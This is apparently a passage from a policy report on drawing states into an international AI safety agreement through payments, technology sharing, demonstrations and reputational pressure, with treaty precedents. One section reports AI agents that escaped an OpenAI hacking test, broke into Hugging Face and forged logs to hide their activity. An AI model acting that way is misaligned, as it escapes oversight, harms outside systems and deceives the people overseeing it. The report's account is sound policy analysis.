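Besides using trade measures to make staying outside an agreement less attractive, members can make joining more attractive by offering money, technology or more time to comply. Members give something up each time a state accepts such an offer, whereas they don't have to carry out a trade threat that works.

### When a payment is worth making

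In the ten-state example, where restraint costs a state 2.5, suppose three states have already joined. A fourth gets 3 by staying out and 1.5 by joining, so it will join only for a payment of more than 1.5. Its restraint would be worth 1 to each of the three members, or 3 in total, so any payment between 1.5 and 3 leaves all four better off. If each member pays 0.6, the newcomer gets 3.3 instead of 3, and the three members get 0.9 each instead of 0.5.

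If the newcomer's burden were 5 instead of 2.5, it would need more than 4 to join, which five members could provide but three could not. A state with a lot to give up may therefore have to wait until the group is large enough to compensate it, which is a problem if the agreement needs that state from the start.

The three founders could pay all seven outsiders to join. This would cost them a little over 10.5 and bring them benefits of 21, so each founder would end up with about 4, while each of the seven would get about 9. Every state would therefore rather be paid to join than be a founder, and a founder could also get 9 by leaving if the others carried on. Payments can enlarge a group only if something else keeps the founders in it. The payments also have to continue for as long as the restraint does.

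### Money and time in the ozone treaty

At their London meeting in June 1990, the parties to the Montreal Protocol created the fund that helped bring in India and China. UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision II/8* set it up for an initial three years from January 1991, to give developing countries that were parties the money and technology they needed to comply. Donors had to contribute on top of their other aid. The fund, now called the Multilateral Fund, pays countries for the extra cost of giving up ozone-depleting chemicals, such as the cost of converting a refrigerator factory, rather than simply for signing.

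The fund's first budget was $160 million, and the parties agreed to add up to $80 million as more countries joined. India's environment minister, Maneka Gandhi, had clashed with rich countries during the talks. At the end of the meeting she said she would urge her government to join, a day after China made a similar announcement, the Los Angeles Times (1990) reported. A year later China confirmed that it would join, and the parties raised the fund to $200 million, according to Hansard (1991), the record of the British Parliament.

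The timing is good evidence that the London package persuaded both governments, but it does not show how much the money alone mattered. The treaty also let developing countries that used little of the chemicals per person delay their obligations by ten years, and later amendments kept separate schedules.

| Chemicals | Rich countries | Developing countries |
|---|---|---|
| CFCs | Phase-out by 1996 | Freeze in 1999, half by 2005, phase-out by 2010 |
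| HCFCs | Phase-out by 2020, with a small allowance for repairs | Phase-out by 2030, with a similar allowance |
| HFCs, which warm the climate | First cuts in 2019 | Freeze in 2024 for most, 2028 for some |

Giving some countries extra time to comply weakens a treaty little when those countries cause little of the harm, as was true of CFCs in the 1980s. The delay also lets them buy substitutes that others have already paid to develop. An AI agreement could give countries without large data centers several extra years to set up a regulator or start inspections. But a ten-year delay in applying a limit on training would undermine the limit, because developers would move to countries where it did not yet apply.

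The fund's budget rose to $510 million for 1994–96 and then stayed between $450 million and $573 million per three-year period until 2023, according to the Multilateral Fund. For 2024–26 it was $965 million. The Multilateral Fund's *Pioneering environmental change* reports that by 2025 donors had pledged $5.14 billion in total and the fund had paid out $3.90 billion. The larger users of the chemicals, whose restraint mattered most to the other parties, received more than nine tenths of the project money that the report breaks down by type of country.

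### The nuclear treaty's offer of technology

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 offers technology instead of money. States without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept international inspections. In return, Article IV confirms their right to peaceful nuclear energy, and parties promise to help them with equipment, materials and knowledge where they can.

Almost every state has joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it is hard to tell how much its offer of benefits contributed. Many members never wanted nuclear weapons, and many wanted an assurance that their neighbors would not build any. The United States and the Soviet Union also pressed their allies to sign.

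A benefit gives countries little reason to join an agreement if they can get it without joining. Countries outside the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty could still get much of the nuclear technology it promised to members. Canada supplied India with a research reactor before the treaty existed, and India used plutonium from it in its first nuclear test in 1974. The International Atomic Energy Agency gives technical help to its members, including Pakistan and Israel, which have not joined the treaty. The main suppliers did not agree until 1992 to sell reactors and fuel only to states that accept inspections of all their nuclear sites, and in 2008 they made an exception for India.

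Ukraine's accession to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty looks more like a trade. Ukraine inherited Soviet warheads in 1991. In a January 1994 deal with Russia and the United States, it agreed to send them to Russia in return for fuel for its power reactors and American money for dismantling missiles. It joined the treaty that December, when it also received assurances that the nuclear powers would respect its borders.

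### Rewards first, penalties later

Sponsors with a limited budget have to choose between rewarding those who cooperate and penalizing those who don't. *Reward and punishment in climate change dilemmas* (Góis, Santos and colleagues, 2019) compares the two in a simulation. Fifty players form random groups of ten. Each player starts with 1 unit and can give up 0.1 to help prevent a disaster. If too few players in a group contribute, everyone in the group risks losing what they have left. Over time, players tend to copy those who are doing better.

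In one set of runs, each group also has 0.25 to spend. It can share this among its contributors or use it to fine the others.

| Contributors in a group of ten | Reward for each contributor | Fine for each of the others |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.028 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 9 | 0.028 | 0.25 |

In a group of ten with a fixed budget for incentives, a lone contributor receives two and a half times what it gave up. When nine contribute, the same budget repays each of them less than a third of what it gave up, but it can fund a heavy fine on the one holdout. The best policy is therefore to reward contributors until half the population cooperates and then switch to fines.

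Rewards alone worked better than fines alone when the risk of disaster was low, but fines had a slight advantage when the risk was high. Combining rewards and fines mattered most when the risk was low and a group needed many contributors to succeed. In the version where three contributors were enough and the risk was low, switching to fines too late did much less harm than switching too early. This gives sponsors who are unsure how much support they have a reason to keep offering rewards for longer.

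The switching point is exactly one half only if a fine and a reward of the same size are assumed to have equal effect. The model also assumes that players imitate one another instead of negotiating, and that someone has already raised the money. Góis and colleagues note that international agreements rarely have any means of punishing anyone. But the recommended order fits the earlier findings about treaties, since a fixed fund is worth most to each member while the group is small, and a trade ban hurts outsiders most once the group is large.

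### Holding members with their own money

*Long-Term Climate Treaties with a Refunding Club* (Gersbach, Hummel and Winkler, 2021) proposes a way to keep countries in an agreement after they join. Each country pays a fee into a common fund, which invests the money. Every year the fund pays some of it back, with larger refunds for countries that have cut their emissions more. Each government decides how much to cut, but a country that leaves loses all future refunds.

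In the ten-state example, suppose all ten states join and each deposits 16. Ignoring interest, the fund returns 1.6 a year for ten years to every state that restrains itself. A state that left would gain 1.5 a year and lose 1.6, so it stays. But a state that stayed out from the start would get 9 a year from the restraint of the other nine, compared with 7.5 if it joined. The deposit therefore keeps members in but doesn't attract new ones, and Gersbach and colleagues accept that free riding remains a problem when countries decide whether to pay the fee.

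Gersbach and colleagues simulated a climate agreement among twelve regions. All twelve would take part if they had to count only about 27% of the harm that their emissions do to one another. Warming would then reach about 2.4°C, compared with 3.1°C without an agreement and less than 1.8°C under the best joint policy. The fund would need $2.64 trillion. Gersbach and colleagues put this at 0.326% of world output, but by their annual figures it is about 3.3% of one year's output.

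If every region paid the highest fee it would be willing to pay, China would get back $180 billion more than it put in, and the United States $75 billion. Africa would pay $108 billion more than it received, and India $57 billion. The regions most afraid of climate change would be paying those that make the largest emissions cuts. Gersbach and colleagues suggest lower fees for poor countries. An AI agreement designed this way would pay its largest refunds to the United States and China, because they would be restricting their AI development the most.

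They suggest starting the club with ten to twenty of the largest emitters, which would agree to drop the plan if any of them refused. Smaller rich countries would follow, and then developing countries. But they doubt that countries would abandon an agreement because one stayed out, since nearly all the others kept to the Paris climate agreement when the United States announced its withdrawal. Lending countries the money for their fees would make joining easier but would weaken the scheme, because a country could leave and default on the loan.

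### What an AI agreement could offer

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) notes that many benefit-sharing agreements are exchanges. Under the Nagoya Protocol, for example, companies and researchers get access to a country's plants and other genetic resources, and in return they share the benefits they get from them. In *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025) apply this idea to AI, where states could make access to its benefits conditional on joining a safety agreement. The benefits could be resources for building AI, the use of finished systems, or a share of the profits.

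Computing power is the most flexible of the resources. Members could build a shared data center, much as European states share the cost of the particle physics laboratory CERN, or pay for time on commercial clouds. The advantage of cloud time is that members can adjust it or cut it off. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) suggests working with development banks to link funding to participation in cloud computing oversight.

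*International Institutions for Advanced AI* describes a possible Frontier AI Collaborative, an international body that would develop or acquire advanced models and distribute them. States could get access to its safe technology in return for regulating AI more strictly or limiting its military use.

Technical help would cost less. Rich countries could pay for training, research grants and staff for new regulators, though trained people often move abroad. Only about a fifth of the AI researchers trained in India were still there in 2022. National AI safety institutes could share test methods and evidence about risks. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share with an International Network of AISIs?* (2025) argues that sharing also helps the country that does it, because its companies face fewer conflicting rules and have less reason to move to places with weak rules.

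A share of the profits could come from taxes on AI companies or from a global fund that owned stock in them. Under the Windfall Clause, proposed in 2019, companies would promise to give away part of any profits above a very high threshold. Money is useful to nearly every government, including those with little use for computing time. About a third of the world's people lack reliable internet access, and only 37% of people in sub-Saharan Africa were online in 2023.

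Founders can give new members a say in setting standards without spending money, but this means giving up some control. The Multilateral Fund's executive committee has seven members from rich countries and seven from developing ones. MIRI's draft treaty, by contrast, would at first leave most decisions to the United States and China.

The value of these offers depends on what a country can get without joining. Dennis and colleagues calculated that in early 2025, moderate use of a leading model through its developer's programming interface cost about $18 a month, which was 9% of monthly output per person in India and 17% in Ethiopia. If prices for the same quality keep falling 13-fold a year, that use will cost less than $1.50 a month within a year, and a discount will soon be worth little. Guaranteed access to the newest models could be worth far more, especially since the United States showed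 in June 2026 that it could bar foreigners from them overnight.

Even generous payments would not sway a state that leads in AI. The Multilateral Fund has paid out $3.90 billion since 1991, and Anthropic spent more than twice that on computing in the third quarter of 2026. Payments suit states without a frontier developer. These states could refuse to host companies that move to avoid the rules, and could help stop chip smuggling.

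Most AI benefits that have reached poorer countries so far came through the market. People in most countries can use the main chatbots, and users in more than 150 countries had downloaded Meta's Llama 2 models by early 2025. The United States also pledged $100 million in 2024 through its Partnership for Global Inclusivity on AI. Microsoft and the Emirati company G42 announced a $1 billion digital program for Kenya, with a laboratory in Nairobi for local developers. China's World AI Cooperation Organization offers developing countries help building AI capacity. Public computing programs in the United States, Britain and the EU mainly serve domestic users. No state has yet had to join a binding AI safety agreement to receive such benefits, so there is no direct evidence of how many states would join to get them.

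### Sharing without spreading the danger

India's 1974 nuclear test showed that help meant for peaceful use can end up in a weapons program. Dennis and colleagues see a similar risk in AI. People could misuse shared systems to develop weapons, and new developers could push everyone to test less and release sooner.

Sharing benefits can also persuade a rival not to race, unless the shared technology makes racing more attractive. In Aarne and Petrie's example, a state with a 20% chance of winning the race to advanced AI expects a payoff of 0.27 from racing, so a promised share of the benefits worth 0.3 would be enough to dissuade it. But if the shared technology raised its chance of winning to 40%, its expected payoff from racing would rise to 0.54, and it would do better to race.

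Most of the proposed safeguards keep the technology under the provider's control:

- Cloud companies could check what kind of work customers are doing, to catch attempts to train high-risk models.
- Developers could offer models through an interface that limits how far users can modify them, with stricter protections against misuse.
- Recipients could accept audits and report on how they use shared resources.
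- Future chips could contain controls on their use, though these still need a lot of research.

*Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) suggests that countries may need to share vetted findings rather than the assets behind them. Members might receive the design of a new vaccine but not the model that produced it. Countries could also start by sharing tools that protect everyone, such as cyber defense software. The United States already shares satellite tracking data with China to prevent collisions.

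These controls make the offer less attractive to governments that want to build an AI industry of their own. A country that has to use one provider's cloud, under rules it can't change, might reasonably see the benefit as a new kind of dependence. The provider could also threaten to withdraw the benefit unless the country makes unrelated concessions.

### States that join for the money

A state that joins only for the money does no harm if it follows the rules, because the other members still get the restraint they wanted. But it could take the benefits and ignore the rules. To guard against this, the Multilateral Fund pays for approved projects, and the refunding club pays for cuts already made. An AI agreement could likewise release computing time in stages, after inspectors confirm that the state has completed each step.

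A state that makes itself more dangerous to get larger benefits is harder to deal with. North Korea announced in 1993 that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The next year it agreed to stay and to freeze its plutonium program, and the United States promised 500,000 tons of fuel oil a year and two power reactors, which an international consortium would build. The freeze lasted about eight years. In 2002 the United States accused North Korea of secretly working on uranium enrichment, and the oil shipments stopped. North Korea left the treaty in 2003, and the consortium never finished the reactors. Members of an AI agreement could reduce the temptation to seek larger benefits this way by fixing them in advance for all states of a given kind, so that a threat would not increase what a state receives.

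### Promises that donors may not keep

Governments that are promised benefits for joining an agreement have good reason to doubt they will receive them. In 2023, only five of 31 rich donor countries exceeded the UN's target of giving 0.7% of national income in aid. At the UN climate conference in November 2026, countries pledged $50.2 million to the Adaptation Fund, a sixth of its annual target, according to Yeni Şafak's *COP31 pledges to Adaptation Fund reach only $50.2 million*. Ukraine gave up its nuclear warheads partly in return for assurances about its borders, but Russia took Crimea in 2014.

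Even the Multilateral Fund is now short of money. An expert panel estimated that developing countries would need between $1.23 billion and $1.69 billion for 2027–29, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda*. allAfrica reported that the parties agreed in late 2026 on $695 million, including $335 million left over from earlier years. The new money comes to $120 million a year, down from the $175.2 million a year the parties set for 2024–26 in a decision published by the UNEP Ozone Secretariat.

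Companies' promises are no more reliable. OpenAI at first capped its investors' returns and assigned anything above the cap to its nonprofit parent, but it dropped the cap when it restructured in 2025. Dennis and colleagues think companies are more likely to keep such promises if the promises become legally binding before the profits appear. Donors could also pay into a fund before other states sign, as in the refunding club, so that those states can see the money is there.

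The ozone treaty also protects developing countries if aid falls short. Its London amendment, reproduced in the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Annex II* (1990), recognizes that developing countries can meet their obligations only if the promised money and technology arrive. A country that doesn't get enough help can notify the treaty's secretariat, and the others may not start proceedings against it for breaking the rules until the parties have met to decide what to do. An AI agreement could copy this for duties that cost money, such as running a regulator, but not safely for a ban on dangerous training, since a country could use one missed payment as an excuse to start training.

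## Showing outsiders that the danger is real and the rules are workable

A demonstration changes what a government expects to get by joining an agreement, whereas trade rules and payments change what it actually gets. A demonstration can affect whether the government believes that the danger is serious, that it could follow the rules without giving up too much, and that inspectors would catch a member that cheated.

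Persuading outsiders only that the danger is real, or only that the rules are workable, may achieve little. A government can accept that frontier AI is dangerous and still refuse to join because it expects its rival to cheat. *On the preconditions for large-scale collective action* (Jagers, Harring and colleagues, 2019) explains that information campaigns about environmental harm seldom change behavior because each person still gains by carrying on as before. It adds that most people will cooperate if others do, though most of the evidence comes from small groups.

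### How precisely states must know the danger

In 2014 Barrett and Dannenberg published an experiment on what happens when people do not know exactly where a danger begins. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) describes its rules. Players in groups of ten each had €20 at risk and €11 to spend on poker chips. Each could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 and up to ten at €1. Every chip bought paid each player €0.05. If the group bought too few chips to reach a threshold, each player lost €15. Players could make nonbinding pledges before buying, and they played only once.

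A group could reach a threshold of 150 if each member bought ten cheap chips and five expensive ones. That would cost each member €6 and save each €15. But if the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, each additional chip in that range cuts the risk of disaster by about one percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to its buyer. With the €0.05 payment, a €1 chip brings its buyer only €0.20. The middle column of the table repeats this calculation for the other ranges.

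| What players knew about the threshold | Value of one more €1 chip to its buyer | Groups that avoided the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | €15.05, if it completes the 150 | 80% |
| 145 to 155 | €1.55 | 40% |
| 140 to 160 | €0.80 | 0% |
| 135 to 165 | €0.55 | 0% |
| 100 to 200 | €0.20 | 0% |

Every group failed when an expensive chip was worth less to its buyer than it cost.

Unlike these players, governments can react to news as it arrives, so Hurlstone and colleagues ran a longer game with 240 people in 40 groups of six. Each player had $40 and could give $0, $2 or $4 in each of ten rounds. If the group's total fell short of the threshold, everyone lost 90% of what they had left. Ten groups knew that the threshold was $120. The other thirty knew only that it lay between $0 and $240. Halfway through, twenty of those thirty received an unexpected message that narrowed the range.

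| What players knew | Average total per group | Average chance of avoiding the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly $120 | $119.00 | 90% |
| $0 to $240 throughout | $101.40 | 42% |
| Narrowed to $84–$156 | $109.40 | 38% |
| Narrowed to $108–$132 | $124.20 | 61% |

The more precise message clearly raised contributions in the second half of the game. The chance of success rose from 42% to 61%, but with only ten groups in each version, this increase was not statistically significant. Only two of the ten groups that received the more precise message gave the $132 in total, or $22 a player, that would have made them certain to avoid the loss.

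When players knew only that the threshold lay somewhere in a wide range, they pledged less than they had proposed for the group and then gave less than they had pledged. Proposals, pledges and contributions roughly matched when players knew the threshold to within a narrow range. Governments that sign an AI agreement because of a vague danger may likewise do less than they promised.

Nobody knows where the danger point for AI is, and experts disagree on how to measure it. The computing thresholds in existing proposals differ by a factor of 10,000. A government that gives up one large training run can't tell whether this makes a catastrophe less likely, like a player who buys one chip when the danger point could be anywhere from 100 to 200. These experiments suggest that general warnings about AI, however alarming, will not be enough to make states restrain themselves.

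An AI incident also differs from the messages in the experiment. It may suggest that the danger is closer than people thought, but it doesn't narrow down where the danger begins. Hurlstone and colleagues did not test such a warning, and they write that it could either create urgency or make groups choke under pressure. Their players also knew exactly what they would lose, whereas governments disagree about how bad an AI catastrophe would be and whether one is possible. MIRI's research agenda, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), lists how to create a common understanding of AI risks as a question that still needs research.

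### What followed the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack when AI agents built on them escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI acknowledged a few days later that its models were responsible (Hendrix, *How the OpenAI-Hugging Face Hack May Affect the Geopolitics of AI Governance*, 2026). Nearly 700 agents took part and tried to cover their tracks (The Korea Times, *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety talks*, 2026).

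| Date in 2026 | Event | Connection with the break-in |
|---|---|---|
| May | Trump and Xi discuss an official AI dialogue | None, since it came earlier |
| June | US order sets up voluntary reviews of models before release | None, since it came earlier |
| Late July | Over 1,100 AI company employees petition the US government | The break-in prompted the petition |
| 21 September | Leaders of 20 countries call for control of frontier AI | The text cites recent incidents |
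| 24 September | The United States and China agree on a channel for reporting incidents | Possible, but the talks had begun earlier |
| 29 September | Six companies sign the White House Accord | One clause covers unintended hacking |
| 9 November | Governments and companies pledge in Paris to test models and share warnings | Unclear |

The connection is clearest for the petition, which asked the US government to support international work on tools for controlling the pace of AI development but did not oblige signatories to slow down. Euronews covered it on 29 July in *The people building AI now want governments to slow down* (2026). According to the Russian-language site InfoCity, the head of Anthropic signed it. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, did not, but he called the break-in the first safety incident he had felt at gut level.

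The September call came from Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre. The official text, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), mentions AI systems that had recently circumvented testing safeguards. But *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (Anews, 2026) reports that Støre said he and Stubb were responding to concerns from representatives of AI companies. The two explanations are compatible, since the circumvention may have caused some of those concerns. A simpler explanation for the timing is that world leaders were gathering in New York for the UN General Assembly.

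The presidents of the United States and China had already discussed a dialogue in May, before the break-in, according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. The break-in gave the two countries an example of what they might need to report to each other.

In the White House Accord, companies promise to ensure that their models do not hack other systems in unintended ways, Business Standard reports. Recent incidents probably prompted this clause. It can't be credited to the Hugging Face incident alone, because several had come to light by then, including tests in which Anthropic's models reached outside systems.

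The incidents therefore probably influenced what these texts contain, and may have led to some of them being issued sooner. None of the texts limits how capable a model may be. The signatories of the September call ask for mandatory testing, outside evaluation and shared incident reports, and suggest a new international body that would act when AI crosses certain thresholds. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* notes that the call doesn't define those thresholds. SBS News' *20개국 "AI를 인간 통제하에" 선언…양대산맥 미·중은 빠져* reports that it doesn't require or request that anyone slow down.

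Most of those who signed the call would give up little under it. They include the leaders of Germany, Canada, Singapore and Kenya. The United States and China, whose companies would do most of the testing, did not sign. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* that Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign either. Stubb told Politico that he wanted to create momentum for others to join. The number of countries that had signed rose from 20 to 21 in a day.

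Governments can also draw different lessons from the same event. In Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack*, Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, objected to talk of "rogue" AI, arguing that the models had pursued an assigned task with the access they were given. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a UN panel of 40 experts, drew two lessons in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). The immediate one was that basic cybersecurity had been neglected. The graver one was that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own and hide what they do. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control. A government that accepts only the first lesson will want better-secured tests but has no reason to limit development.

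An incident can even make a leading state more eager to race, because it shows how powerful the technology is. In Aarne and Petrie's example, a leader with an 80% chance of winning expects a payoff of 1.08 from racing, compared with 1 from an agreement. If an incident raises its estimate of the chance of catastrophe from 10% to 30%, it expects only 0.84 from racing, so it joins the agreement. But if the incident also raises the value it places on winning from 1.5 to 2, it expects 1.12 from racing and is slightly more inclined to race than before. Trump's response fits this pattern. He has resisted calls to slow down on the grounds that this would help China catch up, according to SecurityWeek's *US Proposes AI Incident Alert System in Talks With China, Bessent Says* (2026).

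### Learning that the rules are affordable

Policies spread between governments for several reasons, including learning that a policy worked elsewhere, imitating a respected government, and competing with a neighbor for business. Charles Shipan and Craig Volden studied the spread of smoking restrictions among the 675 largest American cities between 1975 and 2000. They found evidence of all three, but the effect of imitation faded soonest, and large cities imitated others less than small ones did. If states behave similarly, a small country may quickly join an AI agreement because a respected neighbor has signed, while a large power will want evidence that the agreement works. However, American cities are not strategic rivals, so the study is weak evidence of how Washington and Beijing would behave.

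Competition can also spread weak rules. If a country with few restrictions attracts data centers, its neighbors may loosen their own rules to keep up.

Much of what governments learned about replacing CFCs and the harm they caused came after a first binding commitment. The Montreal Protocol originally required rich countries only to halve their consumption by the end of the 1990s. As companies developed substitutes, the parties agreed in 1990 to end consumption by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date to 1996. New evidence of damage to the ozone layer also encouraged them to go further. Governments that joined later could see factories already working without CFCs, so they did not have to rely on a forecast of what the change would cost.

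AI companies could show in the same way that some safety rules are workable. If the six signatories of the White House Accord hire outside auditors and keep releasing products on time, other governments will have less reason to fear that audits would seriously harm their own companies. But success with audits wouldn't show what states would lose by limiting training. Refrigerators still keep food cold without CFCs, but a less capable model is a poor substitute for a state that wants the most capable one.

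### Showing that cheating would be caught

The best precedent for a verification trial comes from nuclear testing. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting underground tests to 150 kilotons, but the United States did not ratify it for many years, partly because it doubted that it could measure Soviet tests accurately. In August and September 1988, each country measured a nuclear explosion at the other's test site. They then negotiated stricter verification rules, and the treaty took effect in December 1990. The end of the Cold War made agreement easier, but the trial also addressed the doubts about measurement that had helped delay ratification.

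AI has had no comparable trial between rivals. National AI safety institutes have tested models together, and in 2025 several, including those of Singapore, Britain and Japan, ran a joint exercise on AI agents. Such exercises help the institutes agree on how to test models and compare results. They don't show that inspectors could find a secret training run, because the institutes know which model they are testing. No government appears to have joined an AI agreement because of these exercises. In November 2026 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for testing models before release, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

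A more persuasive trial would copy the one in 1988. One team could hide a forbidden training run among the ordinary work of a large data center, and inspectors from a rival state could try to find it. The organizers would publish how long the search took, how often the inspectors missed the run and how often they raised a false alarm. The length of the search matters because a cheater gets a much smaller head start if inspectors catch it within a week than if they take a year. A failed trial would make the rules look less workable, and could teach cheaters where to hide.

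According to Jagers and colleagues, people are much less likely to break a deal when each side can easily watch the other, but monitoring works less well as the number of participants grows. An agreement among the few states able to train frontier models should therefore be easier to verify than one that requires monitoring every country's data centers.

The Hugging Face break-in, in which OpenAI's agents tried to hide their activity by forging logs, may have weakened confidence in inspections. A government could reasonably wonder how foreign inspectors would detect cheating if a company can lose track of agents in its own tests. But inspectors enforcing a limit on training would mostly need to know where the chips are and how heavily they are used, which is easier to check than what hundreds of agents are doing.

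### When success encourages free riding

If an agreement visibly makes the world safer, it also shows outsiders how much they already gain from it. In the ten-state example, each state's restraint gives every state a benefit of 1 and costs that state 2.5. Suppose new evidence convinces everyone that the benefit is really 2. With seven members, an outsider now gets 14 by staying out, up from 7. By joining it would get

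8 × 2 − 2.5 = 13.5,

so it still stays out, though it now gains only 0.5 by doing so instead of 1.5.

The evidence also shrinks the stable coalition from three states to two. Two states now gain overall by restraining themselves together, since each gains 4 and loses 2.5. A third would get 3.5 by joining and 4 by staying out. The ten states end up with a combined 35 out of a possible 175, or 20%, down from 30% before the evidence. Evidence that a state loses less by restraining itself has a similar effect. If the loss falls from 2.5 to 1.5, the stable coalition again has two members.

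Success can also hide the danger. If restraint prevents accidents, outsiders see several quiet years and may conclude that the warnings were exaggerated.

In the example, free riding ends only when a state's own restraint benefits it more than it costs. With a benefit of 1, the cost has to fall below 1, and then every state restrains itself without an agreement. A demonstration that improves the benefit or cost by less than this still reduces the trade penalty or payment that sponsors need to bring in the next state. If the benefit rises from 1 to 2, the payment needed to persuade an outsider falls from just over 1.5 to just over 0.5.

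## Reputational pressure on governments

A government may also join an agreement because staying out would make it look bad. Other governments may trust it less, its own citizens may blame it for not joining, and banks may see the country as a risky place to do business.

In the ten-state example, a state gives up 1.5 by joining a group of three or more. Suppose each member's disapproval lowers an outsider's standing by 0.2. With seven members, an outsider loses 1.4 and still stays out. With eight, it loses 1.6, so the last two states join. But if each member's disapproval lowers an outsider's standing by only 0.1, the tenth state stays out even when the other nine have joined. How much disapproval hurts a government varies a great deal from one agreement to another.

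### How a norm spreads

In 1998 the political scientists Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink described how an idea about proper conduct becomes something states expect of one another. Campaigners, whom they call norm entrepreneurs, first persuade a few governments, usually with the help of an organization such as the Red Cross. At this stage governments rarely accept the norm without strong pressure at home. Once enough governments accept it, others follow quickly, even without pressure at home. Finnemore and Sikkink call this second stage a norm cascade. Governments join because they want to look legitimate or to conform, or because their leaders want esteem.

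Finnemore and Sikkink estimated that a cascade rarely begins before about a third of all states have accepted the norm. The campaign for women's suffrage began in 1848 and had persuaded twenty states by 1930, roughly a third of those that then existed. Another 48 followed in the next twenty years. Reaching a third of the UN's members today would take 65 states. Finnemore and Sikkink add that some states matter more than others, above all those without which the norm can't achieve its purpose. A country that neither made nor used landmines, for example, was not critical to banning them.

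The one-third estimate for when a norm tips is based on a few successful norms, and Finnemore and Sikkink acknowledged that nobody had yet explained why tipping occurs or how to predict it. The treaties banning landmines and nuclear weapons both passed the one-third mark without the leading military powers, and then developed very differently.

By May 1997, about 60 states supported a ban on antipersonnel mines. France and Britain, which both produced the mines, began to support the ban in the middle of that year, and 122 states signed the Mine Ban Treaty in December. Petrova, who studied this treaty and the 2008 ban on cluster munitions, argues that such norms can gain wide support partly because great powers oppose them. One possible reason is that supporters no longer have to weaken the text to keep opponents in the negotiations.

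In July 2017, 122 states voted to adopt the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. It had 50 ratifications by October 2020, 68 parties by the end of 2022 (just over a third of the world's states), and 74 three years later. None of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined, nor has any NATO member. Sweden voted for the text but decided in 2019 not to sign it for the time being, after reports that Washington had warned of damage to defense cooperation.

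Nearly all the parties to the nuclear ban had already promised not to acquire nuclear weapons, so they gave up little by joining. But the landmine ban won over some countries that made and used mines. It also seems to have influenced the United States, which is outside the treaty but used almost no antipersonnel mines after 1991. Mines were of limited value to most armies at the time, though, and when their value rose, the stigma no longer restrained some governments. The United States agreed to supply mines to Ukraine in 2024, and by February 2026 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland had left the treaty, reducing its membership from 166 to 161. All five border Russia, as does Norway, which stayed in.

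### Neighbors and citizens

In *Mobilizing for Human Rights* (2009), Beth Simmons found that governments were more likely to ratify human rights treaties when more countries in their region had done so. Some of them had little intention of complying. A government whose neighbors have all ratified stands out if it hasn't, and Simmons argues that some ratified mainly to blend in. Sponsors of an AI agreement could therefore concentrate on one region at a time, though some of the signatures they gained would be insincere.

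Simmons also found that human rights treaties changed conduct mainly where people could use them against their own government. Ratification put the subject on the national agenda, gave lawyers something to cite in court, and gave campaigners a promise to hold the government to. The effect was strongest in countries between stable democracy and harsh autocracy, where people had a reason to organize and some freedom to do so.

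Even a non-binding agreement can be used to put pressure on governments. The Soviet Union signed the Helsinki Final Act in 1975 largely because it wanted recognition of Europe's postwar borders. The act also contained promises on human rights, and dissidents in Moscow and Prague soon formed groups to demand that their governments keep those promises.

Moscow underestimated this effect, but a government that foresees it has a reason not to sign. An AI agreement would also put more pressure on Washington than on Beijing, because American campaigners could sue, lobby and publish evidence that their government was breaking it, while Chinese campaigners would have much less room to do so. Washington might therefore expect the agreement to constrain it more, even if the text treated both alike.

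### Blacklists and banks

No treaty backs the standards of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 founded in 1989 to fight money laundering. In *Demystifying the Financial Action Task Force*, a review of a book by the political scientist Julia Morse, Zerden (2022) explains how FATF influences governments anyway. FATF has 39 members, but regional bodies apply its standards to more than 200 economies. Teams of experts assess each country's laws and how well those laws work. Three times a year, FATF publishes a "grey list" of countries with serious weaknesses that have promised to fix them, and a "black list" of the worst cases.

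In Morse's account, foreign banks respond to a listing by adding checks on their own that make transactions slower and more expensive, although FATF doesn't require them to do anything drastic for most listed countries. Banks in the listed country lose business, so they press their government to pass the missing laws. Morse traces this process in Thailand and the Philippines. The government can't easily negotiate an end to this pressure, because it comes from thousands of private decisions abroad.

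Morse (2019), in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing*, found that banks moved resources away from listed countries and that the lists significantly increased the number of states with laws against terrorist financing. Morse estimated that cross-border bank liabilities fell by about 14%.

Case-Ruchala and Nance (2021), in *FATF Blacklists Don't Work the Way You Think They Do*, question whether markets do the enforcing. Later research traced much of the disagreement to missing data. The 14% estimate rests on 656 quarterly observations that include only ten of the 47 countries listed in the period. With all 47, plus 88 countries never listed, there are 2,680 observations, and the estimated fall shrinks to about 2%, which is too small to distinguish from no effect. Listing had no clear effect on foreign investment or World Bank aid either. Banks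 have many other lists and can buy detailed information on individual clients, so they may learn little from a country's place on the grey list.

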